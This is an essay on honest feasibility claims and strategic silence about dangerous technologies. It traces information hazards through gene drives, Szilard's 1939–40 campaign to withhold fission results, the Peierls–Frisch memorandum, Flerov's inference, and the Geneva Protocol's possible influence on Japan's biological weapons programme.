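# Honest Feasibility Claims and Strategic Silence about Dangerous Technologies

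## What a feasibility claim is and how it can do harm

A researcher who concludes that people could build a dangerous technology must decide whether to say so. Physicists faced this decision over nuclear fission in 1939, and cryptographers face it now over quantum computers that might break common encryption. Speaking can alert the officials and scientists who can prevent harm, but it can also attract people who will build the technology.

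The biologist Kevin Esvelt faced the problem in 2013, soon after laboratories began using CRISPR, a molecular tool for making precise changes to DNA. He realised that if a scientist gave an animal both an edited gene and the editing tool, its descendants could inherit the tool and repeat the edit in every generation. This is called a gene drive, and it can spread a trait through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Esvelt first thought of using it to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria. The next day he "woke up absolutely terrified", he recalled in *We can change the DNA of an entire species — in the wild*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?* He wondered whether he could tell anyone and how likely it was that somebody else would discover the same thing. He chose to make the idea public before testing it in a laboratory.

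### Claims, methods, demonstrations and forecasts

A feasibility claim is a statement that people can build a given technology, with or without an account of how. It differs from a method, which is a set of instructions, and from a demonstration, in which somebody builds a working version. It also differs from a forecast of when the technology will be built. For example, in the mid-1950s the US government was still paying for research on fusion power while coming to see it as "a very long range prospect", in the words of OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*, a Department of Energy history.

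The idea, the method and the first demonstrations of gene drives came in different years. Austin Burt proposed a similar system in 2003, when nobody had an efficient tool for building one. In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) described a method that used CRISPR but gave no working example, and they called the result a "currently theoretical technology". Esvelt's group demonstrated a gene drive in yeast in 2015, and another team did so in fruit flies the same year. Within two years of the paper, according to Jezebel's *This scientist is trying to stop a lab-created global disaster*, scientists had made gene drives work in four species. Esvelt had instead hoped that others would first put their proposals before colleagues and the public. It is hard to say how much his paper sped up this work, since he says in the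 interview *A single escaped organism is all it’ll take…* that the fruit-fly team built its system independently.

In 2018, a team published its synthesis of horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, and a dispute followed over whether such a demonstration is worth its risk. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, pointed out that specialists already knew laboratories could do this, because others had assembled far larger genomes. News articles then made the possibility clear to everybody else. The team had counted proving that the synthesis was possible among the benefits of the work. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) rejected that reasoning because it would let scientists create a pandemic risk in order to show that one exists. A written claim that pointed to the earlier genomes would have given much the same warning, though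 probably with less force.

A rough calculation helps explain how a claim with no technical detail can matter. Let *p* be a builder's own estimate of the chance of success, *V* the value the builder places on having the technology, and *C* the cost of trying. A builder who weighs nothing else starts work when *pV* > *C*. If *V* is 100 and *C* is 20, a builder who puts *p* at 0.1 expects a return of 10 and doesn't start, but one who puts it at 0.5 expects 50 and does. A credible feasibility claim raises *p*, and a demonstration raises it further. A method lowers *C* because the builder no longer has to find one. A forecast changes *V* because most builders care more about a payoff in three years than one in thirty. Real builders don't always follow this rule, and a state at war may start with a very small *p*. Defenders make a similar calculation when deciding whether to pay for protection,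 so the same claim can influence them too.

### Information hazards

This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Of the many types he lists, three matter most for feasibility claims, and a school examination can illustrate all three.

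A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as the answer key to an exam. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without details. A teacher who jokes that somebody could hide notes behind the label of a water bottle creates an idea hazard, because the pupils can work out the rest. An attention hazard is a risk from drawing attention to something people already know or could easily find out. Every pupil knows that a phone can search the web, but a stern announcement about phones in the toilets may give some of them the idea of cheating that way.

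Feasibility claims are mostly idea hazards and attention hazards. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the thought of using fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He added that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make imitation more likely. Attention matters because a person who wants to do harm must search among countless options, and public discussion of the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search. Esvelt left the citations out of a passage where he complained that dangerous biological details are a few clicks away. He told his readers that he had done so on purpose, because each new link makes such details a little easier to find.

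Trying to conceal an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He set aside the harm that false information does, such as a false assurance that a carcinogenic drug is safe, as a separate and often obvious matter. Feasibility claims are hard to sort this way because people may not yet know whether a claim is true when a researcher makes it. The *p* in a builder's calculation is a belief, so a claim that is false when made can still lead builders to start work.

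This happened with fusion power. On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist working in Argentina, had achieved the controlled release of atomic energy without uranium. Scientists abroad soon dismissed the claim, according to *Proyecto Huemul*, a history from the international fusion project ITER. Stix (1998), a veteran of the American programme, wrote in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* that Richter's work had no value but that the reports of it were an important stimulus. The Princeton astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer heard the news as he was leaving for a skiing trip to Aspen, and he spent the trip thinking about how magnetic fields might contain gas hot enough for fusion. He took a design to the US Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May, and funding began on 1 July.

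Spitzer had already been discussing thermonuclear processes with the physicist John Wheeler, and he did not believe that Richter's apparatus could get hot enough. The announcement seems to have fixed his attention on the problem, and it made officials willing to listen. Soviet physicists had failed to interest their funders in a fusion plan, but the resistance disappeared once the Argentine news broke. Fusion power is a peaceful aim, and the affair mainly hurt the Argentine treasury. If Richter's false announcement had been about a weapon, it might have started weapons programmes in several countries.

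### From full publication to false denial

Researchers who believe that something hazardous is feasible have more options than speaking and keeping quiet. Full publication gives everyone both the claim and the method. Esvelt and his colleagues did this with gene drives, but only after consulting experts from several fields, who agreed that misuse would be difficult because a gene drive spreads slowly over generations, is easy to detect by sequencing, and can be overwritten by a later drive. They also argued that people deserve a say in research that will alter ecosystems they share. But Esvelt allows that some research ideas may be so hazardous that sharing them publicly in any form would be unwise.

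Partial disclosure means publishing the claim that something can be done while withholding the method. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe a similar case, in which the withheld information concerned a discovery. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. With the journal's agreement, they kept the genetic sequence out of public databases. This kept it from would-be poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment, and it made the report harder to check. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

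A researcher can also warn officials or peers privately. Esvelt wrote to the few people then working on gene drives about ethics and safety, but some never answered. He and his colleagues later learned that the fruit-fly team's forthcoming paper, meant as a guide for other laboratories, did not mention safeguards. After they contacted the team, it added safeguards to the paper. Private warnings depend on knowing whom to warn, which is easier in a field of a dozen people than in one of thousands.

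Strategic silence means withholding a belief about feasibility, without saying anything false, in order to influence what others build. It is difficult to study because successful silences leave few traces. Lewis and colleagues can offer only "stories" of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising result and published nothing. The recorded cases are disproportionately those in which somebody spoke, as Frédéric Joliot did in 1939 after Leo Szilard had asked him to hold back results on fission. Silence also ends as soon as one person who knows speaks, so it is subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many well-meaning people decides for all of them because any one of them can act alone.

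False denial goes further, because the researcher calls a technology infeasible while believing it is feasible. A sceptic who sincerely thinks a technology is impossible and turns out to be wrong has made an ordinary mistake. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, and historians usually need letters, diaries or secret memoranda to do so.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the most common philosophical definition of lying, which requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A false denial is therefore a lie, but silence is not, because it makes no statement. Misleading falls between the two, because the speaker says something true, or at least defensible, that leaves a false impression. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher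 Jennifer Saul, repeats her example of Bill Clinton's sentence about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was true if the relationship had already ended. A chemist who says "nobody has ever made this work" while privately expecting someone to manage it soon misleads in the same way. Withholding is harder to classify. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives a broader account of deception, under which deliberate withholding counts when it leads an uninformed person to a false conclusion. Strategic silence can fit that account if it is meant to let others keep thinking that the technology is impossible. Whether lying is morally worse than other forms of deception is a separate question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and moral theories of honesty differ on it.

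A common reason for silence is to gain time. Differential development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set out the policy in *Differential technology development*, and in a forum post about their preprint they credit the concept to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Their model is low-emission energy, which can limit the damage from climate change if it arrives early. They would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect people from the danger, safety technologies make the dangerous technology less risky, and substitutes provide the same benefit more safely. The policy requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude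 that both are sometimes possible. A feasibility claim can speed up both the people building a dangerous technology and the people defending against it, so the policy alone is not enough to decide whether to make one.

### Prestige and stigma

What researchers say about feasibility also depends on how it will affect their careers. Working on a topic or taking it seriously can bring them prestige or stigma, which affects their grants, jobs and publications and can expose them to ridicule. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) calls the most severe form of stigma a "reputation trap". His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, which Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons made famous in 1989. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the subject fell into disgrace. Other scientists now avoid it for fear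 of losing their own reputations, and those who take it seriously cannot argue their way back to respectability because their colleagues have already dismissed them. Price reports that when two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for cold fusion in 2015, a plasma-physics journal declined to have the paper reviewed and a preprint archive refused to host it.

Cold fusion is a contentious choice, and Price had made a dinner bet about one inventor's reactor. He and his colleagues also concede that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. But they worry about the harm caused by dismissing the exceptions. Doctors were slow to accept that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and patients went without better treatment as a result. A similar delay in accepting a new route to a pandemic could lead to millions of deaths.

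Bostrom describes a related effect as a signalling hazard. If a topic attracts cranks, serious people who work on it look flaky, so the best researchers and their sponsors avoid it. Some stay but use heavy formalism and expensive equipment, which cranks find harder to imitate. Like strategic silence, the resulting quiet deprives defenders of a warning, but these scientists are protecting their careers rather than trying to influence what anyone builds.

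Scientists who work on respectable topics are rewarded for publishing. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. Esvelt adds that scientists hide their plans before publication so that rivals cannot scoop them. For hazardous research this is close to the worst order of events, because colleagues learn of the work only when everyone else does, too late to suggest a safer experiment.

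Some people have deliberately used prestige to counter stigma. In 2012 Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn were planning a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Price remarked that some of the subjects were regarded as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. They decided the centre should be a "reputational counterweight", lending Cambridge's name to neglected risks until researchers could establish which deserved attention.

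## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

Between 1935 and 1940 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other nuclear physicists to stop publishing results that might lead to an atomic bomb. His campaign collapsed in April 1939 and largely succeeded a year later. Szilard kept his letters and telegrams, so historians can follow some of the decisions almost day by day. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) draws on these records, the papers of the French group, and interviews with several of the physicists.

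### Moonshine and a secret patent

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy with existing means and knowledge was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) attributes the remark to irritation. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms with a beam of protons in Rutherford's laboratory, and the press had promised an end to manual labour. Each split released plenty of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced.

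Rutherford probably meant what he said. Years earlier he had told a friend in private that he slept soundly because, on a planet this old, atoms would already have set each other off if they could. He had a motive for discouraging the idea, since in 1916 he had told an audience he hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. But his public and private statements agree, so his claim looks like an ordinary mistake about what physicists would discover rather than a false denial.

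Szilard had left Germany that spring and read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he was pondering it on a walk when, as he crossed Southampton Row, it struck him that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he saw at once that such a reaction might make these bombs possible. He didn't know of any such element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong.

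In the spring of 1934, Szilard applied for a British patent on chain reactions. He warned officials of a small but real chance of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The only way to keep a patent secret was to assign it to the government, so he assigned his to the Admiralty, and it stayed sealed until 1949. Physicists of his generation had begun using patents to keep some control over their work, according to an interview by MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with risks from AI, but secret patents were unusual. This one probably hid very little. A German physicist who obtained it would have learned mainly that someone thought the subject worth hiding, because the reactions it described would not have worked.

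Szilard also tried to recruit his colleagues. In 1935 he told one professor that his own ideas might cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think action "premature" until it was too late.

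The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. According to Weart, they thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money because he patented physics, and they saw secrecy as alien to science. When Szilard asked Patrick Blackett about testing a large block of beryllium, Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried unsuccessfully to raise £2,000 for Szilard to test all the elements one by one.

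This low standing may have kept the chain reaction hidden more effectively than the patent did. Szilard still hadn't tested uranium when other people discovered fission in it. With Weizmann's £2,000, he might have tested it several years before the war.

### Counting neutrons

On 21 December 1938 Szilard asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard heard about it in January 1939 from the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton, and on 26 January he telegraphed London to cancel the withdrawal.

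Fission releases energy, but a chain reaction needs each fission to cause at least one more on average. Suppose a fission releases an average of *n* neutrons, and a fraction *f* of them split other nuclei while the rest escape or are absorbed by other material. Each fission then causes an average of *k* = *nf* further fissions. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. After a hundred rounds, a thousand fissions become about 14 million when *k* is 1.1, and fewer than one when *k* is 0.9.

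Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on *n*, the average number of neutrons released per fission. To sustain one, half of all the neutrons must split another nucleus if *n* is 2, but fewer than a third if it is 3.5. Measuring *n* was hard because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many used to start the fissions. In early 1939 only two groups were trying. At Columbia University in New York, Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi led experiments that gave about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski got between three and four. The true value is about 2.5, so the French figure made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

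### Two ideas of caution

Szilard wanted the Columbia physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction before anyone had measured anything. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to raise this with Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

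Szilard thought this conversation set the terms of the whole dispute. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. They could differ in this way even if they agreed on the odds. Fermi was applying scientists' usual caution about unproved results, which guards against the embarrassment of announcing something that turns out to be false. Szilard was thinking like an engineer who has to plan for a flood that probably won't come.

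Fermi did not hide his estimate, however, and he didn't always play the matter down. In February the news agency Science Service quoted him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. In March he went to Washington and explained the work to naval officers, who were more interested in submarine engines than in bombs. He objected to withholding results from other scientists, because he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

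### The telegrams of March and April 1939

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and "extremely dangerous" bombs might follow. He said that some physicists in New York were wondering whether to stop publication, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his colleagues had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable had come by mid-March, when they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons, though they did not yet say how many.

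The Columbia group had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Shortly afterwards Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

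Then they learned of the French note. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that the important number was still unpublished, and that if the Columbia group stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because they would see his results and he would not see theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took a while to decide.

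While Pegram deliberated, the émigrés sought support for delaying publication. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, signed a telegram asking whether Joliot would delay publication too. The plan was better than the 1935 one. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their claim to a discovery, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Blackett and Cockcroft promised support in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb would work or that anyone could keep the matter from military experts, but he agreed to join. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* also agreed.

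The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service had told the American press in February about neutrons seen by Richard Roberts of the Washington group. Szilard replied that Roberts had found a different kind of neutron, which uranium gives off some seconds after fission, and that disclosing this was harmless. He was right, but a Science Service release in March had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming Roberts's. The last French telegram read: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards Joliot."

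Joliot's colleagues later gave Weart and others several reasons for the decision. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, because they assumed it would take tons of ordinary uranium. They cared much more about nuclear power, and they might not get funding for it if others published first. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They could hardly believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia department. Weart suggests that they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

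One group's decision to publish overrode the agreement of at least five others to delay publication, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But Bohr and Fermi, who had agreed to the delay, thought a bomb unlikely, just as the French did. Joliot also feared a rival and wanted to impress a patron, and Szilard had too little prestige to reassure him.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. According to Szilard, this was partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew the results, so Rabi concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

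### What the April paper started

On 7 April, the day of the last telegrams, the French sent their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. The physicist Georg Joos wrote separately to the Reich Ministry of Education, which called a conference for 29 April. The participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. By the summer the German army had its own office for nuclear research. In Britain George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg thought the French paper important enough to alert the government. On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could.

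There is less evidence for the Soviet Union. Weart says only that the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, and others to write to the Academy of Sciences about uranium. Badash and colleagues repeat a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told his students that the discovery of fission meant a bomb could destroy a city.

Weart thinks that Szilard came "within an inch of success" and that his failure was disastrous. Badash and colleagues are more doubtful about secrecy in general. They describe an earlier pact at Columbia, where John Dunning noted on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep its fission experiment quiet. They think the pact could not have worked, because independent discoveries are common and one laboratory cannot keep a whole field quiet. Newspapers covered the subject widely. *Science News Letter* linked fission to explosives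 on 11 February. When the American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April, one newspaper ran a headline about physicists debating whether experiments would "blow up 2 miles of the landscape".

The two accounts concern different information. By April the idea of a fission bomb was in the newspapers, so nobody could have suppressed it. The number of neutrons might still have been kept secret, since only two groups had the means and the interest to measure it. The British and German governments did not start collecting uranium during two months of public speculation, but both did within a week of the French paper. This is fairly strong evidence that they acted because of the number more than the idea.

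Even a short delay might have mattered, because war broke out in September and scientists in France, Germany and Britain then stopped publishing on fission. If Paris and Columbia had both waited five months, German physicists would have had to measure the number themselves. But British physicists, who later did more than anyone to show that a bomb was practical, would also have lost their warning. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge reviewed the published research in *Die Naturwissenschaften* and concluded that a large enough mass of uranium would explode with great violence, so by then readers everywhere could see the danger.

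Szilard meanwhile took his warning to the American government. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Szilard was now urging scientists to keep silent while pressing officials to listen, and he saw no conflict between the two. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but the committee did very little for months.

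### What physicists withheld in 1940

The United States was neutral, so its journals kept printing fission research after the war began. Szilard asked Briggs to address this. He pointed out that physicists who were not yet established would be making a sacrifice by not publishing, and suggested a special fund to compensate them. Briggs's committee did not take this up. At a meeting in April 1940, Szilard got only an admiral's suggestion that the physicists might censor themselves.

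Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper which concluded that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it yet. To put pressure on the government, he and Einstein let the White House know that the paper would appear unless the government wanted it withheld, and another meeting of the Uranium Committee followed. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

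A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi had just measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi "really lost his temper", Szilard recalled, but Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous year, asked Fermi not to publish, and he complied.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, and neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret. This was true enough, but it misled Turner into thinking that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, when none existed yet. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

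Three weeks later the same journal printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. They had not noticed its connection to bombs. People can't know to withhold a dangerous result until somebody tells them it is dangerous, and telling them spreads the idea. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication, which helped to settle the argument.

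Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then found a way to organise the silence. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and around the beginning of June he spoke up for censorship at a meeting of its research council. The council appointed a committee on publications and put him in charge of uranium. Without waiting for further authority he wrote to the editors of scientific journals and proposed a voluntary procedure:

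- Editors would send papers on fission to his committee before printing them.
- Committee members would pass each paper round by mail and comment on it.
- The committee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.
- Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

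The promise of a date and an acknowledgement dealt with the fear of losing credit, which had worried Joliot. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. But German troops were now pursuing what was left of the French army, and he felt that the United States was "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without any government involvement.

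Szilard's arguments in 1940 were much the same as in 1939, so his success this time must have come from changed circumstances. France was falling, and Breit could approach a handful of editors from inside the National Academy, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory in several countries to agree.

### Did the carbon figure mislead German physicists?

Weart argues that if Fermi had published the carbon measurement, he could have led German physicists to take a different approach, and the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Later in 1940 the Germans measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart adds that Soviet physicists also did not take carbon seriously at first, and that the British followed the French in preferring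 heavy water. The correct figure would therefore have been new to several groups.

Silence left the German error without an obvious correction, though it did not cause the error. The error's importance is disputed. The historian Mark Walker gave it less weight in his 1989 book on the German project. In his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the carbon had spoiled the measurement, but the army still chose heavy water because purifying enough carbon looked too expensive. If Walker is right, Fermi's figure would have strengthened Hanle's case, but the army would still have objected to the cost.

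Even a working reactor would not have given Germany a bomb. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gave other reasons the German effort stalled. Its scientists were divided, and when the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. On this evidence, withholding the figure probably slowed German work on a reactor, but there is little reason to think it determined whether Hitler got a bomb.

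### A few kilograms

German physicists also never clearly worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany at the University of Birmingham, wrote a paper on how to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it because he "didn't want to draw unnecessary attention" to the subject, but went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not explode and that nobody was likely to separate enough of its rare form, uranium-235.

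In the spring of 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, another refugee at Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would take. Physicists had been thinking in tons, but Peierls and Frisch estimated a few kilograms, which an industrial state might be able to produce. They reported this to the British government in a secret memorandum, an example that quantum computing researchers have since compared with their own position. The government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check the argument. Its July 1941 report concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. Churchill approved a British project, and that autumn, after a briefing on the same findings, Roosevelt told his scientists to go ahead.

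The memorandum was a feasibility claim made privately to officials who could act on it, and it had the effect Szilard had hoped his own warnings would have. But Holloway found that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, relied on Peierls's published paper to calculate a critical mass of about ten kilograms by 1941, without having seen the memorandum. The German invasion then kept them from publishing the result. Withholding the answer thus delayed competent physicists who already had the method by perhaps a year.

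It is still unclear why Heisenberg did not reach the same conclusion. When he heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he at first thought that some dilettante had fooled the Americans, and he was confused about how much material a bomb needed. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg had known all along and hid it so that Germany would not build a bomb. If so, this would be the most important case of strategic silence in this history. Others think he never saw it, and Peierls, his former assistant, said he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway also describes a middle position, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never made the effort to find out. This seems the most plausible, because his confusion among his own colleagues is hard to reconcile with a carefully kept secret.

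### Flerov and the empty journals

Published research continued to help people who wanted a Soviet bomb. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov urged the military to take up atomic energy and cited recent papers, "most of them published abroad" (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Breit's scheme did not cover newspapers, and a 1940 article in the *New York Times* alerted Soviet researchers to American and German progress, according to a Carnegie Corporation summary (1995) of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*.

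Papers on fission then stopped appearing. Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off. They reported this major result in the *Physical Review*, but it drew no comment, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. The German invasion of June 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research. Flerov wanted to restart it, but neither his colleagues nor government officials would listen.

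Flerov became more determined when he looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. Breit's committee had released some harmless papers, but evidently too few to hide the gap. In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear programme.

Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that it isn't clear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence in the MAUD report, which a spy had passed on and which reached Moscow in October 1941. But German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report. Flerov's evidence was much vaguer but would have been harder to fake, because it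 depended on dozens of physicists not publishing. Reports of German work on a bomb arrived by another route. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

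## Biological weapons, 1925 to 2001

Flerov inferred that the Americans had a secret project because they had stopped publishing. People who set out to make biological weapons are said to have drawn similar conclusions from a treaty, an enemy's public warnings and false reports that the enemy planted. One of them explained his reasoning at the time, in a message that survives.

A warning leads to a weapon only if it draws a builder's attention, the builder turns that interest into a programme, and the programme succeeds. If each step had a one in five chance, fewer than one warning in a hundred would lead to a weapon, so evidence that a warning drew attention is only weak evidence that it led to a weapon. The builder might also have become interested, started a programme or succeeded without the warning.

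### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva to discuss the arms trade signed a protocol against the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Bacteriological weapons were a late addition. According to a treaty history hosted by NTI, a non-profit organisation, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for war, France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland asked to include bacteriological methods. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the agreement belonged to the laws of war and did not prohibit acquiring or stockpiling the weapons.

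Shiro Ishii was a Japanese army doctor who later led Unit 731, the centre of Japan's biological weapons programme. According to a popular story, the Protocol gave him the idea. In the version in Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, he reasoned that a weapon the world was willing to outlaw could benefit an expanding Japan. Lewis and colleagues also state as fact that the ban inspired the programme. They cite the historian Seth Carus but quote nothing Ishii wrote or said in the 1920s.

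The dates fit the story. The online encyclopedia article *Shirō Ishii* says that Ishii was calling for a programme by 1927 and left for a two-year tour of the West in 1928. But it adds that he probably exaggerated his travels to mislead investigators, so his later statements about his motives deserve caution. He also argued that bacteria would cost less than other weapons, which would have appealed to his superiors with or without a treaty.

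Soviet officers took up the same idea at about the same time for a different reason. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates their programme to about 1928 and links it to the epidemics of the First World War and the Russian Civil War, in which disease caused more casualties than weapons did. Ishii, an army doctor in Japan, could have drawn the same lesson. The Protocol may well have caught his attention, but the evidence for that is thin, and the evidence that he would have done nothing without the Protocol is weaker still.

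Japan then built a programme, which according to Zilinskas was the only one close in size to the Soviet Union's by the start of the Second World War. Unit 731 killed prisoners in experiments, and Japanese forces used biological weapons in China. The weapons' military value is less clear. Another Japanese detachment repeatedly contaminated water sources on the Soviet border, but Zilinskas found no information on whether this worked.

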